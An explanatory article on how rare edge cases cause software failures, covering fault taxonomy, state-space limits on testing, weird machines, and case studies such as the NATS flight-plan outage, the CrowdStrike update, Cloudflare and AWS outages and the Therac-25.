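# Rare edge-case failures in software and what they imply for the reliability of AI systems

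## What is an edge-case failure, and how does a program reach a state nobody designed?

An edge-case failure occurs when a program goes wrong on an input, or in a situation, at or beyond the limits of what its designers had in mind. The program may have run well for years, and the input may be valid. In August 2023, a single valid flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans for British airspace. Any one use of a mature program is very unlikely to fail this way, but programs now run so often, and control so much, that somebody meets the unlikely case sooner or later. The same worry applies to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. These systems include language models, which developers now use to build agents that carry out whole tasks.

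Unlike a pump, a program does not wear out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli call reliability a meaningless idea for software taken on its own, because a program is either correct or incorrect and stays that way. A program's failures look random only because its inputs vary, and occasionally one triggers a defect that was there from the beginning.

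### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives what has become the standard account of how a defect leads to harm. A fault, or "bug" in everyday speech, is a defect in a program or its design, whether or not it ever does damage. A trigger, which can be a particular input, moment or load, or a combination of these, activates the fault. Part of the program's memory then holds something it should not. This corrupted internal state is called an "error", and it may spread from one component to the next. A failure happens only when the error makes the system's visible behaviour depart from what its users required.

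Suppose a payroll program reserves 365 memory cells, one for each day of the year. On 31 December of a leap year, it writes to a 366th cell, which happens to hold the tax rate. The rate is now wrong, though nobody outside the program can tell. The staff will receive the wrong pay unless the program reloads the rate from a file before it prints the next payslip, in which case the corruption disappears and no failure occurs.

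Until that December the program had a latent fault, one that had been in service without yet causing a failure. Latent faults remain even in code that experts test heavily. The computer scientist John Regehr describes several in LLVM, a set of components for building compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions). In one, LLVM's own code subtracted −9,223,372,036,854,775,808 from zero. That is the most negative whole number that fits in 64 bits, and its positive counterpart is too large to fit by one. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults left in large programs have complicated triggers that depend on the program's internal state as well as the request, so engineers struggle to reproduce the failure even after seeing it.

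The wrong payslip is also a silent failure, meaning a wrong result with no crash or error message. (Avižienis and colleagues use the phrase differently, for a system that stops delivering anything.) To recognise a silent failure, somebody has to know what the right result would have been. A specification of what the system must do supplies that knowledge if it is precise enough to judge an output by. But the specification can itself be wrong, and a program that follows it exactly can then still fail its users.

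A test oracle is whatever decides whether a given output is right or wrong. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed 694 publications on oracles and related subjects, and observed that most testers in industry have no formal specification and must check outputs by hand. Crashes are easier to judge because they are wrong for almost any program, so a tool can detect them without knowing what the program is for. This helps explain why automated testing misses silent failures. Judging outputs is even harder for learned systems because, for example, nobody has defined a good contract summary precisely enough to judge every output.

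### Why nobody can list the states

A program with twenty yes-or-no settings has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of them, and one with thirty has more than a billion. Timing multiplies the possibilities further, because two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Earlier requests also add possibilities, since many programs respond to a request according to what previous ones left in memory.

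In *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra calculated how long it would take to test every multiplication a computer could perform. The computer at his university multiplied 27-bit numbers, so there were 2^54 possible pairs. At 2^14 multiplications a second, trying them all would take about 30,000 years. The machine would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but Dijkstra argued that the multiplier had to be right for every pair, because programmers write in terms of variables without knowing which values will turn up. He concluded that tests can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, at least when the tester doesn't look at how the mechanism works inside.

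Engineers in other fields also cannot test every case, yet they build reliable bridges and amplifiers. Parnas (1985) explained the difference in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. Continuous functions describe how a bridge or amplifier behaves within its operating range, so a small change in input produces a small change in output. If a beam holds at ten tonnes and at twenty, an engineer can reasonably expect it to hold at fifteen. Software moves between discrete states, so a program that gives correct results for 14 and 16 may still fail on 15. Computer hardware also has discrete states, but unlike software, it consists largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively.

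The raw count of states somewhat overstates the problem. If the twenty settings never affected one another, two runs would be enough to test every value of every setting, one with everything on and one with everything off. But some settings do interact, and nobody knows beforehand which ones.

### How `x+x==2*x` can go wrong

In most programming languages, the expression `x+x==2*x` tests whether x plus x equals two times x. This is always true in algebra, but in *On the Unreliability of Programs*, the essayist Gwern collected ways the test can fail, or mislead, on a real computer. The table shows some of them with concrete values.

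| What x is | `x+x` gives | `2*x` gives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000,000 in a signed 32-bit integer that wraps round when it overflows | −294,967,296 | −294,967,296 | The test passes, though both values are wrong |
| NaN, the floating-point marker for "not a number" | NaN | NaN | The test fails, because NaN does not equal even itself |
| The text "1" in JavaScript, where + joins pieces of text | "11" | 2 | The test fails |
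| A C macro that stands for 1+1, without brackets | 4 | 3 | The test fails |
| A variable that another thread changes from 3 to 5 between the two sides | 6 | 10 | The test fails |

The overflow case is the worst of these because the check gives no warning. For floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions and very large values, standard arithmetic with the same precision throughout rounds the same exact value in the same way on both sides of the test, so the sides agree for everything except NaN ("not a number"). Gwern is therefore too pessimistic in suggesting that the test will usually be false at the extremes.

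A program's result can also depend on how it is compiled. The C standard does not define what happens when a signed integer overflows, and compiler writers take this as permission to assume that it never does. The LLVM Project Blog's *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #1/3* (Lattner, 2011) explains that a compiler may therefore replace `X*2/2` with `X`. If X is 2,000,000,000, the simplified version gives 2,000,000,000, while multiplying with wraparound and then dividing gives −147,483,648. Yodaiken (2017), in *the c standard versus c and the mother of all hacks*, objects that such rewriting relies on theorems that are false for fixed-length integers. Whoever is right about the standard, the compiler's settings can decide which answer the program gives, so a programmer cannot tell from the source code alone.

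Hardware can also cause failures. For several years, the software that builds Gwern's website crashed occasionally inside old, stable code. The cause was a bad memory chip, which ordinary use did not stress enough to reveal. Operators of very large fleets of computers also have to deal with processor cores that sometimes add or multiply incorrectly.

Gwern concludes that no line of code, however simple, deserves a confidence of one error in trillions. The argument is based on experience, which covers far fewer than trillions of lines and already includes some of these errors. It is sound for the average line, but much weaker for a particular line whose types, compiler and hardware somebody has checked. Much of Gwern's list also consists of things that could happen, with no estimate of how often they do.

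### A program that can count to 63, but not beyond

Even very small programs can have edge-case failures. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape and a short table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which internal state it enters next. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram examined all of the roughly four billion machines with four internal states and two symbols, each of which has just eight rules. More than nine million of them correctly compute n+1 when the tape starts with the number n in binary. Others almost do, such as machine number 118050142, which gives the right answer for every n up to 62 but returns 72 instead of 64 when n is 63.

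Wolfram shows how this happens with a still smaller machine of three states, which is right up to 6 and then turns 7 into 9. Normally the head moves left, carrying a digit where necessary as in schoolbook addition, and then returns without changing anything. But when the binary form of n ends in 111, the head makes extra movements on the way back and writes wrong digits. A first failure is most likely at a number whose binary digits are all ones, such as 63, which is 111111.

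How often a fault like this causes trouble depends on who uses the program. Another of the three-state machines works up to 14 and then fails at every number that is one less than a multiple of 16. It never fails for a user whose numbers stay at or below 14, but it fails one time in sixteen for a user whose numbers are spread evenly over a wide range. These users have different operational profiles, meaning the distribution of inputs and conditions in real use. Because a failure rate depends on the operational profile as well as the program, a good record with one group of users may not carry over to another.

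Wolfram found these machines by enumeration, and nobody would write an adding program that way. He grants that most bugs come from human slips, such as counting one too many. So the examples show that a tiny program can give a long run of correct answers before it fails, but not that this is common in programs people write. This limitation matters less for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules someone designed. Wolfram expects surprises there too, but he offers no experiment on a neural network to support this.

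### Weird machines

A program that enters a state nobody designed often keeps running, applying its ordinary instructions to data that no longer means anything. Security researchers realised that an attacker can exploit this systematically, and they called the result a "weird machine". According to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, the term first appeared in a talk in 2009.

Dullien (2017) made the idea precise in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. The programmer has in mind an intended machine, with certain states and certain moves between them. The real processor can be in many more states. Some represent states of the intended machine, and others are brief intermediate steps between those states. The rest are weird states. Once the processor is in a weird state, the program's code still determines how each further input changes its state. Somebody who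 works out what each input does can then use inputs as instructions for an unplanned computer, called a weird machine.

Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, and gives out a secret to anyone who sends its password. A flowchart of it has four boxes, although the number of different contents its memory could hold runs to about 80,000 digits. One version of the server keeps its records in a linked list, where each record takes three cells: the password, the secret, and the address of the next record. The attacker may flip one bit of memory, once, and otherwise sends only ordinary requests. The attack goes like this:

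1. The attacker stores and retrieves a few pairs until the victim's record lies directly behind one of the attacker's own.
2. The attacker flips a bit in an address, which now points one cell too far. The server from then on reads the attacker's record out of step, with the attacker's secret in the place of the password and the victim's password in the place of the next address.
3. The attacker sends that secret as if it were a password. The server accepts it, deletes the record, and in tidying up writes an address, the number 12, over the victim's password.
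4. The attacker sends 12 and receives the victim's secret.

After the bit flip, the server still runs its own unaltered code. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, the term reflects a change in how researchers understand such attacks, which they once attributed to a programmer's error and came to see as an endemic property of the target. But how much harm a corrupted state can do depends partly on the design. Dullien's second version of the server keeps its records in a plain table and searches the whole table each time, and he proves that the same attacker gains no significant advantage from the bit flip.

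A program can enter a weird state without an attacker. Dullien lists programming mistakes, hardware faults and errors in copying the program as possible causes. If no attacker is choosing the inputs, the program processes whatever arrives next, and it may visibly fail long after the trigger, in a part that contains no fault.

### The arithmetic of scale

Let p be the chance that one use of a program fails under a given operational profile, and let n be the number of uses. The expected number of failures is np. If the uses are independent and p stays constant, the chance that all n succeed is (1−p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1−(1−p)^n. Butler and Finelli use the same formula.

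If p is one in a million, somebody who uses the program ten times a day will wait about 270 years, on average, for a failure. A service that handles a million uses a day will average one failure a day, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day and a 99.9% chance over a week. The user and the operator can therefore form quite different opinions of the same program from their own experience. A control system that reads its sensors ten times a second processes 864,000 inputs a day, so a program can reach such numbers without a million customers. Setting an upper limit on p from a record with no failures requires statistical bounds and a great deal of use.

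Dijkstra applied similar arithmetic to the components of a program. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of about p^N. A program with a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has a 37% chance of being correct.

The 63% figure holds only if failures are independent, and real triggers tend to arrive in bunches, for instance when many customers send the same unusual date on the same day. The expected number of failures, np, is the same with or without independence. But if failures came only in batches of a hundred, an average of one a day would mean about 99 days in every hundred with no failures and one day with a hundred.

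## How can one unusual input stop a whole system?

A single input can cause many failures if it stops a program that many other things depend on. Three organisations have published detailed accounts of such failures. The input was a flight plan in UK air traffic control, a detection rule at the security company CrowdStrike, and a list from an internal database at Cloudflare, whose network carries the traffic of many websites.

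### Two waypoints called DVL

NATS, the company that runs en-route air traffic control in the UK, uses a program called FPRSA-R to prepare flight plans for its controllers. Airlines file their plans with Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, which converts each plan to a European format and adds a longer list of the waypoints (named positions) along the route. NATS receives both the airline's original route and the longer list in one message. FPRSA-R picks out the part of the route in UK airspace and translates it for an older system, which passes it on to controllers.

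At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday, FPRSA-R received the plan of a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route passed Devil's Lake in North Dakota and, about 4,000 nautical miles later, Deauville in France. Both waypoints have the code DVL. In its final report, NATS describes what the program did with the plan:

1. It searched the longer list for the point where the flight would enter UK airspace, which was APSOV, and the point where it would leave, which was SITET.
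2. It looked for APSOV in the airline's original route and found it.
3. It looked for SITET in the original route, starting from the end, and did not find it. Airlines do not have to name the exit point.
4. It tried the next waypoint after the exit, ETRAT, which was missing too.
5. It tried the one after that, DVL, meaning Deauville. The original route did contain the letters DVL, but there they stood for Devil's Lake.

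The program now had a UK segment that began at APSOV and ended in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass almost six hours before it reached the UK. The airline's route described the stretch over the Channel only as an airway to the waypoint LGL, which comes right after Deauville in the longer list. If Deauville had not shared its code with the point in North Dakota, the search would have moved on to LGL and succeeded.

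NATS lists six attributes that a flight plan needs, as a minimum, to cause this failure:

| Attribute | In this flight plan |
|---|---|
| Two waypoints on the route share a name | Devil's Lake and Deauville are both DVL |
| Both lie outside the UK, on either side of it | The flight passes Devil's Lake before the UK and Deauville after it |
| One of them is near the UK exit point | Deauville is the second waypoint after the exit |
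| The original route names the waypoint before the UK | It names Devil's Lake |
| The original route omits the duplicate after the UK | Only the longer list contains Deauville |
| The original route omits the exit point | Only the longer list contains SITET |

If any one of these conditions had been absent, FPRSA-R would have processed the plan. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reports that the airline had operated the flight before, but its exact track varied from day to day and the combination had not come up. The review also cites an estimate that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share their code with another.

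FPRSA-R could not process a route that left the UK before entering it. It raised a critical exception, an error the program has no other way to handle, and switched to "maintenance mode" so that no wrong data would reach a controller. The backup took over and received the same plan. Because it ran the same software, it stopped in the same way, and the whole sequence took less than 20 seconds.

Both machines logged that a problem had occurred and when, but not which flight plan had caused it. Restarting the software didn't help, because the message system that feeds FPRSA-R removes a plan from its queue only when FPRSA-R acknowledges it. FPRSA-R kept stopping before acknowledging this one, so every new connection delivered it again. Staff had set up a separate queue to hold back new messages and believed that nothing was reaching FPRSA-R, so they ruled out a single bad plan and looked for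 a more complicated fault. At 12:39 they called the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, whose engineers understood how the two systems worked together. By 12:58 those engineers were directing NATS staff to move the waiting messages out of the way. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, almost six hours after it had stopped.

Meanwhile, staff typed in about 60 plans an hour by hand, whereas the program processed 800 in a busy hour. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00 and to 30 an hour from 13:00. About 2,000 fewer flights than forecast used UK airspace that day. There were no safety incidents, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

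### The twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash brings down the whole computer. To keep up with new attacks, the company sends files of detection rules, which the installed program reads as data. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, the company introduced a new type of rule in February 2024 to monitor named pipes, which Windows programs use to communicate with one another.

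Rules of this type were defined with 21 fields, each holding a pattern to match, but the code that gathered information about activity on the computer supplied only 20 values to compare with them. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed because all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any value, so the program never had to read the missing one. A stress test in March also used a rule that matched anything. CrowdStrike then sent customers four rules between 5 March and 24 April, none of which used the 21st field. These performed as expected, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

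At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company released two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator had approved both. The next time Windows reported pipe activity, Falcon tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. The code checked that the entry was not empty but did not check the length of the list. The memory just past the end of the list happened to contain a number, so the entry passed the check, and the program treated the number as an address. There was no valid memory at that address, so Windows crashed.

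CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. It had already affected 8.5 million devices, according to a Microsoft count reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024). By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows installations were back online.

The rule that caused the failure was ordinary, since the 21st field existed for rules to use. It was unusual only compared with earlier rules, none of which had depended on that field. More than four months of use had shown that the program worked with those earlier rules, but provided no evidence about what would happen when a rule did depend on the 21st field.

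### A list with more than 200 entries

Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to score each request, and websites can use the scores to block bots. The model bases each score on traits called features. Every few minutes, a database query produces a file that lists these features, and Cloudflare distributes the file across its network.

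Cloudflare (2025) traced its outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change let users see descriptions of certain underlying tables that they could already use indirectly. The query that produced the feature file selected a table's columns by table name without specifying the database. It had previously returned each column once, but now it also returned the columns of the underlying tables, which added duplicates to the file.

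The program that loaded the file had room for 200 features, and Cloudflare was using about 60. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size and the number of rows more than doubled. Doubling 60 gives only 120, so the number of rows must have more than tripled to pass the limit.

Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its proxy, the program that handles each request. The new version detected that the file was too large, but its code had no way to handle the error, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The old version kept running but silently gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away many genuine visitors, while websites that ignored the score were unaffected.

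Cloudflare's timeline says the first errors reached customers at 11:28, although the opening of the same account gives 11:20. At first the network repeatedly failed and recovered, because engineers were introducing the permission change gradually and each run of the query produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database it used. The engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, happened to go down at the same time. They stopped the bad file at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30. The faults were in the ordinary code around the model, not in the model itself.

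### Trusted data and shared mistakes

All three inputs came from trusted sources. Eurocontrol had accepted the flight plan, CrowdStrike's staff had written the rule, and Cloudflare's database had generated the feature file. After its outage, Cloudflare promised to treat the configuration files it generates as cautiously as input from its users. In May 2026, Cloudflare attributed that outage and another in December 2025 to code that assumed its inputs would always be valid.

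Stricter input checks would have helped more in some cases than in others. The feature file wrongly listed the same features more than once, and the program could have rejected it. But the flight plan was correct, so a format check would have let it through, and a program that discarded it would have left controllers without data on a real flight.

CrowdStrike's Content Validator checked the rule before release, but it relied on the same mistaken definition of 21 fields that the rule was based on. It could have found the mismatch only by using other information, such as the number of values the code actually supplied. CrowdStrike has since made the validator compare the two numbers and now tests every new rule before release instead of relying on earlier tests of the rule type.

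The NATS backup had a similar weakness. Its separate power supply, data feed and equipment room protected it well against a hardware fault, but it had no protection against a software fault because it ran the same program as the main machine. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent components fail for the same reason. NATS told the panel that it runs different software on the main and backup machines for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, but that the cost of developing and approving a second program is a major constraint elsewhere. A cheaper precaution would have been to avoid sending the backup a flight plan that had just stopped the main machine. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have done this.

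Cloudflare's failure fits this pattern less well. The limit of 200 did not depend on the faulty query. The new proxy detected that the file exceeded the limit, but nobody had decided what the program should do next.

### Could testing have found the flight plan?

NATS argues that it could not have been expected to test for this flight plan. Testers ran the program on large volumes of historic and simulated plans, but there were far too many possible combinations to try them all. In July 2024, NATS added that the six attributes had not appeared together in more than 400,000 test plans, although some of those plans contained other kinds of duplicate waypoint. This fairly describes how hard a blind search would be. Six yes-or-no attributes have only 64 combinations, but the testers would have had to know which six to vary, and even systematic combination testing starts from a list of what to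 combine.

NATS had given Frequentis Comsoft a guide to translating routes. One step in the guide would have prevented the failure by making the program disregard duplicate waypoints that come before the entry to UK airspace, but the company's programmers left it out. Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that the code had turned out to be more complex than expected. A tester working through the guide could have exposed the omission with one artificial flight plan designed to check that step, without searching through combinations.

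NATS explains that not all the steps in the guide were formal requirements, and that testing focused on the output of the whole process. This explains why there was no such test, but it doesn't show that one was impossible. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel would have expected the supplier to test that the code matched the specification, and NATS to confirm this before accepting the software. The panel also recommended that NATS review how it assures the quality of its software. This criticism relies partly on hindsight, because the guide had many steps and nobody knew that this one would matter. But checking every step in a guide is a finite job, unlike testing every possible flight plan.

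A later discovery weakens NATS's argument further. In June 2024, one of its engineers ran the problem plan through the original 2018 version of the program in a simulator. That version also lacked the step from the guide, but it had a separate check for routes that left the UK before entering it. The program therefore sent the plan to staff for manual handling and went on processing other plans. Frequentis Comsoft had left this check out in 2021, when it rewrote much of the route-matching code to support a change in how aircraft use Scottish upper airspace. NATS had not known that the check existed. So the version that failed was about two years old, and a safer version had processed some of the 15 million flight plans in the system's clean record.

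The lost check was a partial test oracle. It could identify some routes as impossible, whichever combination of attributes had produced them, though it could not confirm that a route was right. If engineers cannot test every combination in advance, they have more reason to build in checks like this, which work even on combinations nobody has thought of.

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare could have found their faults by testing one condition at a time, without needing a rare combination, although the right condition is easier to identify after the event. Any test rule with a specific pattern in the 21st field would have made Falcon read past the end of its list. Twenty-one rules, each with a specific pattern in a different field, would have covered the whole definition, and CrowdStrike now requires tests of this kind. A feature file with 201 entries would have shown how Cloudflare's two proxies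 behaved above the limit. CrowdStrike has also added fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs, and both companies now release such updates in stages.

### Whether to stop or carry on

Designers have to decide whether a program that cannot produce a correct result should stop or continue with one that may be wrong. NATS prefers its system to stop, because a controller who sees a false route could make a dangerous decision. That danger is a good reason to keep the false route off the controller's screen, but a weaker reason to stop processing every other flight plan.

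NATS gave the panel two arguments for stopping completely. The error had kept the program from finishing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue, and the program could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. Frequentis Comsoft added that airlines amend their plans, so losing one message could corrupt the updates that follow it. The panel still thought that the system should have been able to isolate the plan, and the behaviour of the 2018 version strongly supports that view. A program could address the reasonable worry about many bad plans by setting aside a single bad plan and stopping only if several failed in a row.

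In Cloudflare's outage, the same bad file reached one program that stopped and another that kept running, so the two outcomes can be compared directly. For most websites, it was clearly better to keep running. At 13:05, engineers reduced the damage by switching two internal services to an earlier version of the proxy, which had the same problem but was less affected. However, the errors were harder to see when the program kept running, because a shop that was blocking its own customers would have received no error message.

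Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes two better options, either of which would probably have spared customers any impact. The program that read the file could have fallen back on known good values, or the proxy could have let requests through when the bot-scoring module failed. In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had since adopted a general order of preference. A service first tries to keep using the last configuration that worked ("fail stale"). If that is impossible, it either lets traffic through ("fail open") or blocks it ("fail close"), depending on which its engineers have judged to be less harmful.

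Whether a service should fail open, letting requests through when a check breaks, depends on what the service is for. If bot scoring fails open, some websites receive unwanted automated visits. Cloudflare's Access service checks people's identity before they can use a customer's applications, so failing open there could admit an intruder. During the November outage, people whose login failed saw an error page and never reached the application, which was inconvenient but the right way for Access to fail.

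Nobody at CrowdStrike had decided what Falcon should do if the 21st value was missing. The company had designed the part of Falcon that reads rules to handle problematic content, but that part could not recover from an invalid memory access inside the kernel. The crash also depended partly on chance. If the number past the end of the list had been the address of valid memory, Falcon could have compared the rule with unrelated data and kept running, and the fault might have stayed hidden for longer. CrowdStrike has since added a check on the length of the list so that Falcon can avoid reading a value that isn't there.

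Fallbacks can have undetected faults because they seldom run. When NATS staff restarted FPRSA-R, the engineer's correct password did not work because they had started a server that lacked the password database. This contributed to a 26-minute delay. NATS also found that its central monitoring system could not control FPRSA-R when both machines were in maintenance mode, which the 2018 tests had not covered. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers used a killswitch, which quickly turns off a rule, on a type of rule they had never used it on before. According to Cloudflare, the killswitch correctly skipped the rule, but the code that ran next looked for the rule's results, which did not exist. This error had been in the code for many years, and it caused Cloudflare to fail to serve 28% of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes.

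## How do timing, load and faulty hardware cause rare failures?

Some programs fail on ordinary inputs, but only when two routine events happen in a particular order, when traffic reaches a certain level, or when a calculation runs on one defective processor core. The flight plan that stopped NATS's program, by contrast, would have stopped it on any day.

### Race conditions and the Therac-25

A race condition is a fault that makes a program's result depend on the order or timing of events it does not control. Suppose two people try to book the last seat on a flight. One process checks that the seat is free, but a second process makes the same check before the first records the sale, so both sell the seat. Both requests were ordinary, and the program would have handled them correctly if they had arrived a minute apart. Programmers prevent this by making the check and the sale a single indivisible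 operation.

The best-known race condition was in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the target into place, along with a filter that evened out the radiation. A beam that strong was extremely dangerous if the target and filter were not in its path.

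In March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, entered a prescription for electron treatment. According to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, she typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common mistake because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed return several times to keep the other values.

The program had meanwhile started setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for edits throughout, but it stopped checking once it had set the first magnet. It also treated data entry as complete as soon as the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen, even if the operator then moved back up. A separate routine read the corrected letter and turned the turntable to the electron position, so the beam came on at X-ray strength with no target in its path. The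 machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". The operator was used to harmless error messages, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient received a second overdose and died five months later.

The program's design made it prone to this kind of fault. *Therac-25 software development and design*, a sidebar to the investigation, explains that several tasks used the same memory at once and coordinated only through shared variables. Testing and setting such a variable were separate operations, as in the seat booking, so another task could run between them.

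The operator's skill helped trigger the failure. A slow typist would not have finished the correction within eight seconds, but this operator had become faster with experience. This change in the operational profile made a failure more likely, even though nobody had changed the program.

The last of the six overdoses, in Yakima, Washington, was caused by a different fault that also depended on timing. While the machine waited for the operator, a routine ran hundreds of times and added one to a variable on each pass. The program checked the turntable's position only if this variable was not zero. The variable held only one byte, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. An operator who pressed the "set" button at that moment could start the beam without the check. AECL corrected this by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding to it.

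Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on individual bugs. The earlier Therac-20 had the same editing fault, but its hardware interlocks kept the beam from coming on in an unsafe setting, so the fault blew fuses and hurt nobody. AECL left such interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software.

### Two programs and one address

A race condition can also arise between programs on different computers. On the night of 19 October 2025, one at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, removed the main address of DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region from the internet's address system (DNS). DynamoDB is a database that many other services depend on.

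DynamoDB spreads its traffic over a large number of machines, so AWS updates the addresses automatically. A program called the DNS Planner regularly draws up a new plan, and three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. The three copies run independently in separate locations so that updates continue if one of them fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of them collided:

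1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began applying it to a list of addresses. Unusual delays forced it to retry several of them.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of these to every address.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had made its check only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
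5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one, and with it every IP address for the service.

The missing plan also kept any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They restored the address information at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, more than two and a half hours after the failure began at 11:48 p.m.

AWS had guarded against simultaneous updates. Each Enactor changed an address in a transaction, an indivisible operation that kept two Enactors from mixing their plans. But the Enactor compared the plans' ages earlier, outside the transaction. If it had repeated the comparison inside the transaction, it would have rejected the old plan. Redundant Enactors protected the system against losing a machine, but they also made the collision possible, because one could overtake another. AWS switched off the automation worldwide until it could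 fix the race and add further protections.

### When servers wait for one another

Programmers usually prevent a race with a lock, which lets only one process at a time use a shared piece of data while the others wait. As more processes need the same lock at once, they spend more of their time waiting, which engineers call lock contention.

Contention for a lock can appear suddenly on larger machines. Suppose each request has to hold a lock for ten microseconds. The server can handle at most 100,000 requests a second, however many processor cores it has. If each core could otherwise handle 5,000 requests a second, eight cores would keep the lock busy at most 40% of the time. Waits would usually be short, so even a test at full load on the eight-core machine would not reveal the problem. Sixty-four cores could handle 320,000 requests a second without the lock, more than three times the limit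 it sets, so under heavy load most of them would be waiting. In some designs, waiting cores keep testing the lock, which slows down the core that holds it, so the server handles fewer requests as demand rises.

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, had a similar failure in November 2026. In July, Microsoft had installed a Windows fix for an earlier problem on the gateway servers that receive the service's traffic. According to the company's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the update spread gradually around the world over several weeks and ran for more than three months without trouble. But the update contained a latent fault that could cause severe lock contention.

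Microsoft had run load tests, but only on older, less powerful hardware. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that the fault affected newer servers with many cores, while the test machines had fewer cores and received a different pattern of traffic. Months of live use had not exposed the fault either, because the gateways had never been under the particular kind of heavy load that triggered it.

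Three conditions coincided on 12 November. About 15 hours before the main outage, a failure in the messaging service Teams automatically switched its traffic to the gateways that Exchange Online used. Nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity was also out of service. Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes this to planned maintenance, although the preliminary report attributed it to an unrelated issue from the day before. Then North American traffic reached its daily peak.

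Requests piled up until servers stopped responding. As designed, Microsoft's traffic management sent users to healthy servers, which then locked up under the extra load. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding. Microsoft keeps its regions partly separate to stop a failure in one from spreading, but a further problem let this one spread anyway. About three hours after the first urgent alert, engineers established that total traffic had not risen. The remaining servers were overloaded because so many others were down.

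Restarting servers helped little because waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. According to Office Watch, Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change did not help because the change was months old, and Exchange Online could not move to the company's other gateway system "for scale reasons". Engineers began restoring the earlier code at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, then brought servers back in batches. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* reports that the disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, almost 24 hours.

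Microsoft concluded in its final report that the three conditions together were within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the fault. This fairly explains how the failure began, but it explains less well why it became global, because the rerouting and the failed barriers between regions determined how far it spread. There was also an early warning when isolated servers began failing in some regions after the Teams traffic arrived, hours before the peak.

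### How a system stays down after the cause has gone

The following table uses invented numbers to show how such a cascade works. In this example, 100 servers share their load equally, and each locks up if it receives more than 100 requests a second.

| Situation | Requests a second | Servers running | Requests per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 7,500 | 100 | 75 |
| 14 servers are out of service | 7,500 | 86 | 87 |
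| Another service's traffic arrives | 8,300 | 86 | 97 |
| Traffic reaches its daily peak | 8,800 | 86 | 102 |
| The ten weakest servers lock up | 8,800 | 76 | 116 |
| Most of the others follow | 8,800 | 20 | 440 |
| The extra traffic leaves and the 14 servers return | 7,500 | 34 | 221 |

All three conditions are necessary here. If the 14 servers were in service, the peak load would be 88 requests per server. Without the other service's 800 requests, it would be 93, and before the daily peak it is 97. If the fault were absent and each server could handle 150 requests, even all three conditions together would do no harm.

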